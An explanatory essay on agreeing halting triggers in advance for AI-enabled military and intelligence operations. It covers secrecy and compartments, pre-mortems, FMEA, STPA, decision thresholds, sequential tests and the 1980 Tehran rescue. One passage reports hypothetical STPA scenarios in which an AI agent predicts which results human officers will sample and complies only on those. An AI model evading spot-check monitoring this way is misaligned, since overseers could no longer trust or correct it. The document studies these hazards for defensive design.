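# Agreeing in advance when to halt an AI-enabled operation, including when the overseers cannot be told the scenario

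## What a halting trigger is and why secrecy makes it hard to agree one

A halting trigger is a condition agreed before an operation starts. If the condition occurs, a named person or mechanism must stop all or part of the operation. For example, a survey drone's autopilot might be required to fly it home if it loses contact with its operator for thirty seconds. This ends the survey but keeps the engines running, since stopping them would crash the drone.

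Such rules matter more as armed forces and intelligence agencies hand parts of their work to AI. An AI-enabled operation is one in which an AI system's output or action affects what happens, whether or not a person approves each step. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes that year's American campaign against Iran, in which US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude inside a targeting platform called Maven. The command generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. At that pace, a fault can affect hundreds of decisions before anyone outside the command hears of the first one. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 made assurance, the work of checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to do it.

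Overseers are people or bodies outside the chain of command with a duty to check the operation, such as a legislator, an inspector, a court, a review board or the AI's supplier. They ordinarily do this continuously, by reading reports, asking questions and following decisions. The law professor Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that stopping is narrower than this kind of human oversight because a stop is a fail-safe, used when the ordinary safeguards have already failed. He argues that it is also broader, since a stop need not involve a human at all. Certified flight-control systems, for example, already override the crew in some conditions.

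A trigger also differs from the physical off-switch, which is only the means of stopping. Perez illustrates this with an accident in a station near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the button, but nobody on the spot had the job of doing so. On Perez's reading, the European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, since it requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something like it but sets no rule on who should use it or when.

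### Perez's four questions

Perez breaks any stop down into four questions:

- What is it technically possible to stop, how quickly, and with what side effects? (Perez's term is "technical affordances".)
- Who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping? ("Epistemic triggers".)
- Whose knowledge counts when someone calls for a stop, confirms it or contests it? ("Epistemic standing".)

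Perez's "epistemic trigger" is only the evidence threshold, while a complete halting trigger requires answers to all four questions before the operation begins.

A dispute from June 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has answered these questions. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, a much broader halt than the government had ordered. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that any power to block a deployment belonged in a transparent statutory process. Access returned in stages and was fully restored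 on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method. Perez thinks the dispute was mainly about standing, meaning who should have the final say on the models' safety.

### Why people agree triggers beforehand

The usual argument for settling a trigger in advance is that people in the middle of an operation are badly placed to call it off. Some of the best-known evidence comes from aviation. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) draws on 37 accidents in which US investigators had named the crew's behaviour as a cause. Tactical decision errors had contributed to 25 of them. Crews commonly carried on with the original plan when conditions suggested changing it, for instance by continuing a landing when they should have climbed away and tried again. Researchers now call this plan-continuation error.

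Orasanu and Martin suggest several reasons for it. Conditions often worsen gradually, so no single cue shows that the plan has failed. A crew that has taken the same risk before without harm expects to do so again. Punctuality and fuel compete with safety, and stress makes it harder to think through what happens next. Turning back also has visible drawbacks, which a pilot finds harder to justify when the signs are ambiguous. Sometimes the crew already knows about the hazard. Berman and Dismukes (2006), in *Pressing the Approach*, an article on a NASA study of 19 accidents, point out that the pilots of Flight 1420 knew from the outset that thunderstorms could affect their approach to Little Rock.

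These are all accidents, however, and Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that their method leaves open whether anyone could identify the same errors on flights that ended well. The studies describe how some crashes come about but not how often crews wrongly continue.

Psychologists have looked in the laboratory for a related tendency called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action, especially one they chose themselves. Barry Staw introduced the idea in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). In his experiment, business students playing company managers gave more money to a struggling division if they had picked it earlier. Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in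 the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people react differently to bad news when it means a financial loss and when they made the first investment.

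Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that participants who had started a course of action judged the information they had gathered with a bias towards reinvesting, and that this bias explained part of the escalation. If that is right, the threshold for "enough evidence to stop" is best set early, before anyone has a result to defend. It may also help to give the decision to someone other than the person who launched the operation. Dunegan tested that remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. The evidence for remedies is also thin. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts, in its entry on *Deescalation strategies*, lists only one attempt to repeat a comparison of remedies, and it failed.

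The psychological evidence is therefore only suggestive, and a drafter would be unwise to rest the whole case on it. Two other reasons for agreeing triggers early hold even if everyone is level-headed. First, arguing about who has authority takes time, and it is better to do that before the operation than during a failure. Second, an overseer who will not see the evidence as it comes in has the most influence at the start, when those who want to run the operation still need the overseer's agreement.

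### What a fixed rule costs

Orasanu and Martin distinguish between rule-based decisions, where a recognised condition such as icing on an aircraft has one prescribed response, and choice decisions, such as picking an alternative airport, where several options involve trade-offs. A halting trigger turns a choice decision into a rule-based one. This spares the officer on duty from having to make the trade-off, but the people who made it in advance could not see the case that officer faces.

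A halting rule agreed in advance will sometimes be wrong. In windshear, a sudden change in the wind, one aircraft may land safely and the next may not. A rule that sends every aircraft away will turn back some that would have landed safely, and nobody can show afterwards which ones they were. Each of these is a false halt, a stop ordered when nothing was wrong. False halts can also do damage. An escalator that stops without cause can injure its riders, and in a chemical plant, as Perez notes, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The opposite error is a missed halt, in which a failure continues because no trigger fired or because nobody acted on one. A fixed rule can also lead to missed halts when a failure occurs that the people who wrote it did not imagine.

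People who are obliged to stop an operation in stated conditions can still be free to stop it in others. If a commander begins to treat the list of triggers as complete, and continues because none of them has fired, the list has made the operation less safe. Unnecessary stops are harder to deal with. The only real defence is to keep binding triggers for failures that are much worse than an unnecessary stop, and to accept that some unnecessary stops will happen.

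### Classification, need to know and compartments

The people agreeing a trigger need to discuss what they are afraid of, and in military and intelligence work they often cannot. The American rules on secrecy come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the federal watchdog for classification, publishes. The office's director confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still defines those rules. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The subjects they may classify include military operations, intelligence sources and methods, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security. That last category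 covers much of what goes into a halting trigger, because describing how a system might fail means describing a vulnerability.

Under the order, a person can see any of this only with a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. Need to know is a determination "within the executive branch" that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. So the branch that runs the operation, not the overseer, decides whether the overseer needs a given fact.

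Compartments narrow access further by restricting a set of classified information to named people, whatever their general clearance. Someone formally told a compartment's contents is "briefed" or "read in". The order provides for one formal type, the special access program. Only a few senior officials may create one, either because the law requires it or because they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules will not protect it. The number of people with access must be reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, the head of an agency may limit ISOO's access to its director, even though ISOO's job includes overseeing these programs.

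The government has a serious case for such limits. An adversary who learned what makes an operation halt could create that condition on purpose, or infer what the operation can detect. Even a list of when and where an operation halted could well show where a hidden sensor works. Under the order, officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new.

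The order also has safeguards against abuse, but they do little for an unbriefed overseer. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law or to prevent embarrassment, but the order invites only authorised holders of the information to challenge a classification, and an overseer outside the compartment is not one. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose secrets to people without clearance when there is an imminent threat to life or the homeland needs defending. That might help on the day of a disaster, but not when a board is drafting a trigger months earlier.

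Secrecy therefore most complicates Perez's questions about evidence and standing. Arguments over whose knowledge counts are usually about expertise, but here a person may have the expertise, the clearance and the legal duty to oversee the operation and still not be allowed to know the scenario.

### An invented example: the strait

In an invented example, a naval task force watches a busy strait for ships smuggling weapons. An AI system uses radio transponders, coastal radar, commercial satellite pictures and one further sensor to assemble tracks, which are records of each ship's positions over time. It scores each track from 0 to 100 for how likely the ship is to be carrying weapons. Every six hours it sends the highest-scoring tracks to a boarding team, which stops and searches the ships.

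A five-person review board sits outside the task force's chain of command, and the board and the task force must agree on halting triggers before the operation can begin. All five hold Top Secret clearances, but the further sensor is in a compartment, and only two of them may know about it.

Suppose those two fear that smugglers will learn to deceive the sensor, so that the system gives high scores to fishing boats, which armed sailors then board at night. They could write a precise condition about the sensor's readings, but their three colleagues could not read it, vote on it or check later whether it had been met. The three could propose a condition based on what everyone can see, such as a run of searches that find nothing. That condition would trigger a halt only after the team had searched several innocent crews, and it might also do so in a quiet month when the sensor was working and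 the smugglers had stayed in port. The task force's commander worries that each false halt will let a shipment through. The company that supplied the AI has nobody briefed on the sensor either, so its engineers might notice the scores drifting but be unable to tell whether the fault was in their model or in the data it receives.

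## Finding the failures worth stopping for: pre-mortems and hazard analysis

The review board and the task force in the strait cannot write a trigger until they have listed the failures they fear. A quick way to make that list is a pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Safety engineers also have slower methods, which go through a system part by part or decision by decision. A pre-mortem draws out what people already know or suspect, while the slower methods can find failures that nobody on the team was worried about, so a drafter with enough time should use both.

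### Running a pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the exercise for people who have doubts about a plan but are reluctant to voice them. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the meeting in a few paragraphs. A fuller procedure appears in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites. Combined, the two give these steps:

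1. The organiser invites the project team, with someone from each specialism. EFCOG suggests adding a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who will question what the team takes for granted.
2. A senior member of the team explains the plan.
3. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
4. Everyone writes down, alone and in silence, every reason they can think of. Klein allows a few minutes for this and EFCOG up to twenty. The silence keeps the most vocal people from setting the direction for everyone else.
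5. Going round the table, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
6. The group ranks the reasons. In EFCOG's version, each person gets three sticky notes and puts them on the risks that worry them most.

In Klein's article, the project manager takes the list away and looks for ways to strengthen the plan, but there is no step for ranking the failures. Klein now also teaches a ranking technique, "Racking & Stacking", in ShadowBox Training's online course *The Power of Pre-mortems*.

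In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for military air-campaign planners. During the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers then revealed a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

That failure needed a better algorithm, and a halting trigger would not have helped. Many of the failures a pre-mortem finds are like this, and the team should deal with them by revising the plan. A failure is a candidate for a trigger if the team cannot rule it out beforehand and if stopping would still limit the damage once it had begun. It should also be much worse than an unnecessary stop, and someone must be able to see signs of it in time. In the strait, the team can address a shortage of interpreters by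 assigning more. A sensor that smugglers might learn to deceive is a candidate for a trigger, although the team still has to decide what reading or result would count as evidence of deception.

### What the experiments measured

As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so a longer list might contain more real dangers or only more weak guesses. Klein's article and EFCOG both overstate this result. Klein's article says the study showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. EFCOG repeats the figure as an improvement of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify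 risks.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. Confidence rose again after the students had thought of solutions, and most in the pre-mortem group. A team using the exercise to find triggers may therefore want to write down possible triggers before it starts on solutions.

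*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) later found a similar drop in confidence. In its first experiment, 53 students received a university's security-breach plan, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (a standardised difference of 0.81, which is large). In a second experiment with 43 students, people working alone and in groups did not differ significantly. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, but the result gives some hope that a pre-mortem could work in a compartment that only one or two people may enter.

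Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A more useful test is whether pre-mortems produce better lists of risks. The best evidence comes from Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared pre-mortems with ordinary brainstorming. According to Collins, teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at identifying "black swans", rare and potentially catastrophic events that planners had missed in the real case behind the scenario.

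Pre-mortems can also skew a list of failures toward outside causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced their overconfidence but led them to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. These were individuals thinking about their own results, and teams may behave differently. Still, a task force that has listed only outside causes, such as enemy action and bad weather, should look again for mistakes of its own.

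There is very little evidence that pre-mortems prevent failures. Gandhi's participants were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed 68 people in ten teams, who came up with an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The most encouraging result comes from field exercises with 52 US Army cadets. Teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used a pre-mortem than when they used a standard military method of evaluating plans, and they took no longer. However, fouls in a timed exercise are small failures. None of these studies involved an AI-enabled operation or compared similar real operations with and without a pre-mortem.

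### Going through the parts: failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components of a system and ask how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what its effects would be. They conventionally score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

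Suppose the task force does this for the strait. Coastal radar sometimes drops out in heavy rain. This is common but not very harmful, and operators notice at once, so the team scores it 4 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 48. Satellite pictures might occasionally arrive with the wrong timestamp, so that the system places a ship where it was an hour ago. This is rarer but more harmful and much harder to notice, so the team scores it 6, 3 and 8, which multiply to 144, and concludes that it should worry more about the timestamps than the radar.

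Multiplying the scores can mislead, though. A catastrophic but very rare failure might score 10, 1 and 4, and the product of only 40 would rank it below the radar failure in the rain. Someone choosing what to stop for should look at the severity scores separately before relying on the product.

FMEA also has trouble with failures in which no part has broken. If smugglers learn to imitate the signal that the secret sensor looks for, the sensor is still detecting that signal correctly. A careful analyst might add deception to the table, but the method doesn't lead them to it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set FMEA aside for a similar reason when they studied AI coding agents inside a frontier AI company. They were worried about dangers that arise from how components interact.

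### Going through the decisions: STPA

They instead used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, either a person or a machine, gives orders to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a model of what the process is doing, and if that model is wrong, an order that fits it may be dangerous. The analysis has four steps.

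The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. In the strait, the losses might be harm to an innocent crew and a weapons shipment that gets through. One hazard is that the boarding team acts on scores that no longer reflect what the ships are carrying. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. The commander and the review board may well disagree about how bad a missed shipment is compared with a terrified fishing crew, and they should have that argument at this step.

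Next the analysts draw the control structure. The AI system sends its list to the boarding team, the boarding team reports its searches to a duty officer, and the duty officer can suspend the list.

In the third step they take each order and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard types of unsafe control action, and the order to suspend the list could go wrong in all four ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | Suspending the list in the strait |
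|---|---|
| Not giving the order when it is needed | The list keeps going out with bad scores, and sailors board innocent crews |
| Giving the order when it does harm | The officer suspends a sound list, and a shipment gets through |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The officer suspends the list after the boarding team has reached the fishing boats |
| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The officer lifts the suspension before anyone has found the fault |

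Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. A suspension might come too late because the officer has the right information but needs permission from the commander, who is asleep. Or the information itself may be late, because the boarding team writes up its searches at the end of a shift and the next list goes out before the officer learns that the last five boats held only fish. The officer may send the order in time but fail to reach a team that keeps radio silence as it approaches a ship. Or the team may receive the order but carry on with the list it printed that morning, because nobody told it that a suspension applies to old lists too.

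Secrecy can also cut off the duty officer's feedback, just as a broken radio would. The technicians who run the secret sensor may notice odd readings hours before the first fruitless search, but if the officer has not been briefed, the technicians may not be allowed to explain what they saw.

Analysts turn their findings into constraints, which are rules the system must keep. Here, one constraint would be that the duty officer must have the results of every search before the next list goes out. This mostly changes the plan, but it also suggests a candidate trigger, since the system could automatically stop sending lists whenever results are missing.

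### What each method finds and misses

Few studies compare hazard analysis methods directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had three groups of seven students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault tree analysis on the third. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. On average, STPA yielded 44 per cent of all the safety requirements found by any method, FMEA 33 per cent and fault trees 23 per cent. STPA took 116 minutes, FMEA 94 and fault trees 88.

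The experiment had only nine sessions, by people with little experience of safety analysis. The percentages are based only on dangers that somebody found, so a danger that every group missed would not have lowered any method's score.

EFCOG reports that teams identified 1,232 risks in 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, an average of 32 in a meeting of about three hours. Of the 425 risks that eventually entered project risk registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from the pre-mortems. The rest emerged only later, when the teams reviewed each activity in turn, which is a good reason to follow a pre-mortem with something more systematic. EFCOG concludes that pre-mortems are far more efficient than other techniques, but it gives no comparable figures for the others.

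STPA does not rank the failures it identifies or, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, address how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because they had no operational data. They also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have identified different hazards from the same material. Machine learning makes the analysis harder because faults can enter during training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version that also covers development and the inner workings of the model. In the paper's comparison, the extension found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but the analysis was more complicated and took longer.

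All these methods depend on what the participants can imagine. The STPA checklist helps because it makes analysts consider a late order even if nobody has seen one. Past incidents can also help. *RiskLens* (2026) surveys software for this purpose, including Farsight, which retrieves incident reports similar to the application a developer is working on, and AHA!, which uses a language model to suggest how a system might harm different groups of people. Carlucci and colleagues also had a language model draft candidate scenarios, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. Such tools are harder to use in a compartment, because nobody may type a classified scenario into an ordinary commercial service and the most relevant past incidents may be in other compartments.

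Some failures will escape every method, but that does not excuse a team that skips the analysis and misses an obvious one.

### Recent use on military and frontier AI

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that structured techniques of this kind, common in nuclear safety and flight control, were not yet widely used to assess AI risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many AI developers report using threat modelling, or working out in advance how someone might misuse a system. Threat modelling covers deliberate misuse better than operational failures, such as a halt order stuck in a queue.

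Carlucci and colleagues' study of a composite AI company, reconstructed from what leading developers have published, shows what STPA and related methods can add. One unsafe action they identified was giving the order to kill an AI agent after it had already done harm, either because the company's decision procedure was slow or because the warning reached the people in charge late. They also found that the published material names someone who can expand a model's deployment early but nobody who can pause or restrict it. Such a person may exist inside the companies, as they point out, but outsiders cannot check.

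*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) has an example closer to the strait. It applies STPA to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats, while human officers check a sample of the results. In one scenario, the agent can predict which results the officers will sample and follows instructions only on those. In another, the agent has found better signs of a bomb plot than the search terms it was given, so an officer who forces it back to those terms makes a missed threat more likely. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they are a reason to avoid any trigger that relies entirely on spot checks or assumes that a correction is always safe.

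In defence, *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommended pre-mortems for AI projects and likened them to the wargames that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already run. Miller and Rosenblum recall in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017) that Miller's outside review team had already used pre-mortems on a couple of dozen US military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and learned something new every time. Miller and Rosenblum ran their pre-mortems in a trusted group and without a written record, because they feared that internal opponents would use the results against a plan or that word would leak to the press or Congress.

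Their fear is reasonable, since people will voice fewer doubts if they expect to see them in a newspaper. But without a record, an overseer cannot find out afterwards whether a commander had foreseen the failure. A group could keep its discussion off the record and still write down the failures it decided to guard against.

### Four failures in the strait

Suppose that the task force and the review board hold a pre-mortem, with the two briefed members also meeting separately, and then work through FMEA and STPA. They remove everything they can fix by changing the plan. They rank the rest by how much harm each failure could do before anyone noticed it, and four remain at the top:

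1. Smugglers learn to deceive the secret sensor, as the two briefed members feared from the start.
2. The duty officer suspends the list too late, because search results arrive after the next list has gone out. This came from STPA, and it would make any of the other failures last longer.
3. The system confuses two ships that pass close together and swaps their tracks, so the boarding team searches the wrong one.
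4. The supplier updates the AI model, and ships carrying weapons begin to score too low to make the list. The commander wanted this higher, because it is the failure that lets weapons through.

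## Turning a feared failure into a measurable trigger

The task force and the review board now have four failures they would stop the operation for. To act on a description such as "the system confuses two ships", a duty officer needs to know what to look at, how bad the reading must be and what to do then.

### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has six parts, and if the drafters leave one out, someone will have to supply it during the operation. For the case where swapped tracks send the boarding team to the wrong ship, a poor draft might read, "Suspend operations if the system becomes unreliable at identifying ships." The table shows this draft beside a better one.

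| Part | Poor draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Unreliability | A boarding in which the number painted on the ship differs from the number on the list |
| Threshold | None | Two such boardings |
| Time window | None | Any period of 72 hours |
| Source of the reading | None | The boarding team, which reads the number off the hull and radios it in before leaving the ship |
| Required action | "Suspend operations" | Stop sending the list and cancel all boardings from lists already sent |
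| Who acts | Nobody in particular | The duty officer, without asking the commander, or the deputy if the officer has not confirmed within ten minutes |

Under the poor draft, a commander who wants to carry on can always call the system reliable enough, and the board would have no agreed measurement to cite in response. The draft can still look safer because it covers more failures.

The better draft counts mismatches over 72 hours, but two mismatches are more alarming if the team boarded three ships than if it boarded thirty. A task force whose pace varies should instead count mismatches in the last ten boardings. Many fishing boats may also have no painted number. Counting every such boat as a mismatch might halt the operation within a day, but counting none would leave out the crews who most need protection. The team could photograph these boats and compare the photos with the satellite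 pictures that the system used.

The source of the reading matters most when the AI system itself is suspect. A system that has swapped two tracks will give the wrong answer when asked which ship is which, so the reading has to come from something the failure does not affect, such as a sailor looking at a hull. The drafters also need a rule for missing readings, because without one a broken radio would look like a day without mismatches.

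### How likely a failure must be

Why two mismatches, and not one or five? The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Call the cost of a false halt F and the cost of a missed halt M, and let p be the probability that the failure is under way, given everything the officer has seen. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Halting is therefore the better choice when

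p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to **p > F/(F + M)**.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a crew's fear. M should include only the harm that a halt would prevent, not harm that has already happened or would happen anyway.

Suppose the system's scores are badly wrong on 1 day in 200. An automatic check on the scores raises an alarm on 90 per cent of those bad days, but also on 5 per cent of good ones. In 2,000 days there would be 10 bad days, with alarms on 9 of them, and 1,990 good days, with alarms on about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alarms would be real, so the probability that the scores are badly wrong after a single alarm is about 8 per cent. Because good days far outnumber bad ones, this is much lower than most people would guess from a check that catches nine failures in ten.

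Whether 8 per cent is enough to halt depends on how bad a missed halt is compared with a false one. If the board thinks a missed halt is 20 times as bad, its threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and the officer should halt. If the commander thinks it is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent, and the officer should carry on. The board and the commander can therefore disagree about whether to halt even if they accept all the same facts.

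A count over 200 days gives the same answer. Halting at every alarm would produce about ten false halts and prevent 0.9 of a failure on average. The false halts would lose 10F, while preventing failures would save 18F on the board's view but only 4.5F on the commander's.

All these figures are guesses, and the 1 in 200 is the weakest because the failure may never have happened. It therefore helps to calculate the rate of bad days above which a single alarm would justify a halt. That threshold is about 1 day in 360 on the board's view of the consequences and about 1 in 90 on the commander's. The two sides then need to agree only on whether the rate is above or below those thresholds, not on its exact value.

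A second alarm can change the decision if it is independent of the first. Suppose it has the same accuracy but uses the results of the searches instead of the scores. Before any alarm, the odds of a bad day are 1 to 199. Each alarm multiplies them by 18, because an alarm is 18 times as likely on a bad day (90 per cent) as on a good one (5 per cent). If both go off, the odds become 324 to 199, a probability of 62 per cent, and even the commander should halt. If only the first goes off, the probability falls below 1 per cent and even the board should carry on.

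A trigger that required both alarms would cause a false halt on 1 good day in 400 instead of 1 in 20. But it would catch 81 per cent of bad days instead of 90, and the failure would continue while the officer waited for the second result.

Two checks are independent if a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Checks that use the same radar feed will both go off when the feed has a fault, and in the extreme case the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 8 per cent. If both checks used the secret sensor, the three unbriefed board members would see two alarms and could not know that both came from one source. They should ask the two briefed members to confirm that the checks share no data.

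The sides could also settle their disagreement by making the halt less disruptive. Suppose that suspending only the night boardings is a quarter as disruptive as a full halt and prevents nearly all the same harm. By the commander's own estimate, missing a needed halt is then 20 times as bad as suspending the night boardings unnecessarily, so a single alarm is enough to justify suspending them.

### Why repeated checks cause false halts

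The unbriefed members might prefer a simpler rule, such as halting after five searches in a row find nothing. Suppose half of a sound system's searches find weapons. The chance that any particular five searches all find nothing is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, but the rule applies to every five consecutive searches. Over 50 searches, a sound system has about a 55 per cent chance of finding nothing five times in a row at least once, so the rule would probably stop an operation in which nothing was wrong.

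The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to test munitions one at a time and stop as soon as they had seen enough. His sequential test keeps a running score of how well the results fit two possibilities. In the strait, these might be a sound system, which finds weapons in half of its searches, and a deceived one, which finds them in a tenth. It works like this:

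1. The score starts at 1.
2. A search that finds nothing multiplies it by 1.8, because this happens 90 per cent of the time with a deceived system and 50 per cent with a sound one.
3. A search that finds weapons multiplies it by 0.2, for the same reason (10 per cent against 50).
4. The drafters choose the errors they can accept, for example a 5 per cent chance of halting a sound system and a 10 per cent chance of passing a deceived one. Wald's formulas turn these into two limits. The operation halts if the score reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the system passes if the score falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

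If the first five searches find no weapons, the score reaches 18.9 and the operation halts. If the first search does find weapons, it would take eight fruitless searches after that to halt the operation. The system passes if the first two searches both find weapons. The error rates hold approximately however many searches the test needs.

They hold for only one test, though. Smugglers might learn to deceive the sensor in the sixth week, so the team must start a new test each time the system passes. Fifty searches allow about ten tests, and at 5 per cent each the total risk of a false halt climbs back to about 40 per cent. To keep the total near 5 per cent, the drafters could limit the risk in each test to half a per cent. That raises the upper limit from 18 to 180, so it would take nine fruitless searches from the start to halt the operation, instead of five. If the system is being deceived,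 the four extra searches will probably be of innocent crews.

The test also covers only the two possibilities it starts with. In a quiet month, a sound system will look just like a deceived one, whatever limits the team chooses. To tell them apart, the team would need further evidence, such as whether the high-scoring ships are behaving like smugglers in other ways.

Clinical trials have the same difficulty, but the committees that monitor them usually look at the results only a few times, on a schedule. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. If they apply that standard at each of five evenly spaced looks, the risk of accepting a chance result at least once is about 14 per cent. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start extremely strict and relax with each look. For five looks,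 limits of roughly 0.0005, 0.13, 0.8, 2.3 and 4.1 per cent keep the overall risk at 5 per cent.

This schedule would suit an operation with a fixed length and regular reviews, but it makes an early halt almost impossible. That is sensible when deciding whether to end a trial early because a drug seems to work, but less so for a newly installed AI system, which may be most likely to fail in its first week. Stuart Pocock's alternative makes it easier to stop early because it uses the same limit, about 1.6 per cent, at every review. The 5 per cent is a convention in either case, and a board that thinks a missed halt is 20 times as bad as a false one should probably accept a higher rate of false halts.

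### Six helicopters: the 1980 hostage rescue

The American attempt to rescue hostages from the embassy in Tehran ended because of a trigger its planners had agreed beforehand. The main public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), often called the Holloway report. By mid-January 1980 the planners had set minimums of seven helicopters for the launch, six at a desert refuelling site and five at the hideout beyond it. They put eight on the aircraft carrier Nimitz.

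All eight helicopters took off on the evening of 24 April. About two hours later, one crew saw a warning of rotor-blade failure, landed and abandoned the aircraft. Another helicopter lost vital instruments in a dust cloud and turned back. Six reached the refuelling site, called Desert One, but one had a failed hydraulic pump that the crew could not repair before daylight, which left five. The commander at the site reported this by radio to the task force commander, who informed Washington, and the President agreed that the mission could not go on. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a refuelling aircraft, and eight men died in the fire.

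The trigger worked well. Anyone at the site could count helicopters, and the threshold followed from how many were needed to lift the rescue force, so nobody had to estimate a probability. The records are less clear about how the planners had written the trigger down and who decided to abort. The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* says the minimum of six was recorded in the plan, but the review group knew of no final plan published before the mission. In the testimony, the task force commander sent Washington a "recommendation" to abort, whereas the Holloway report and the State Department's *After Action Report* call it his "intention".

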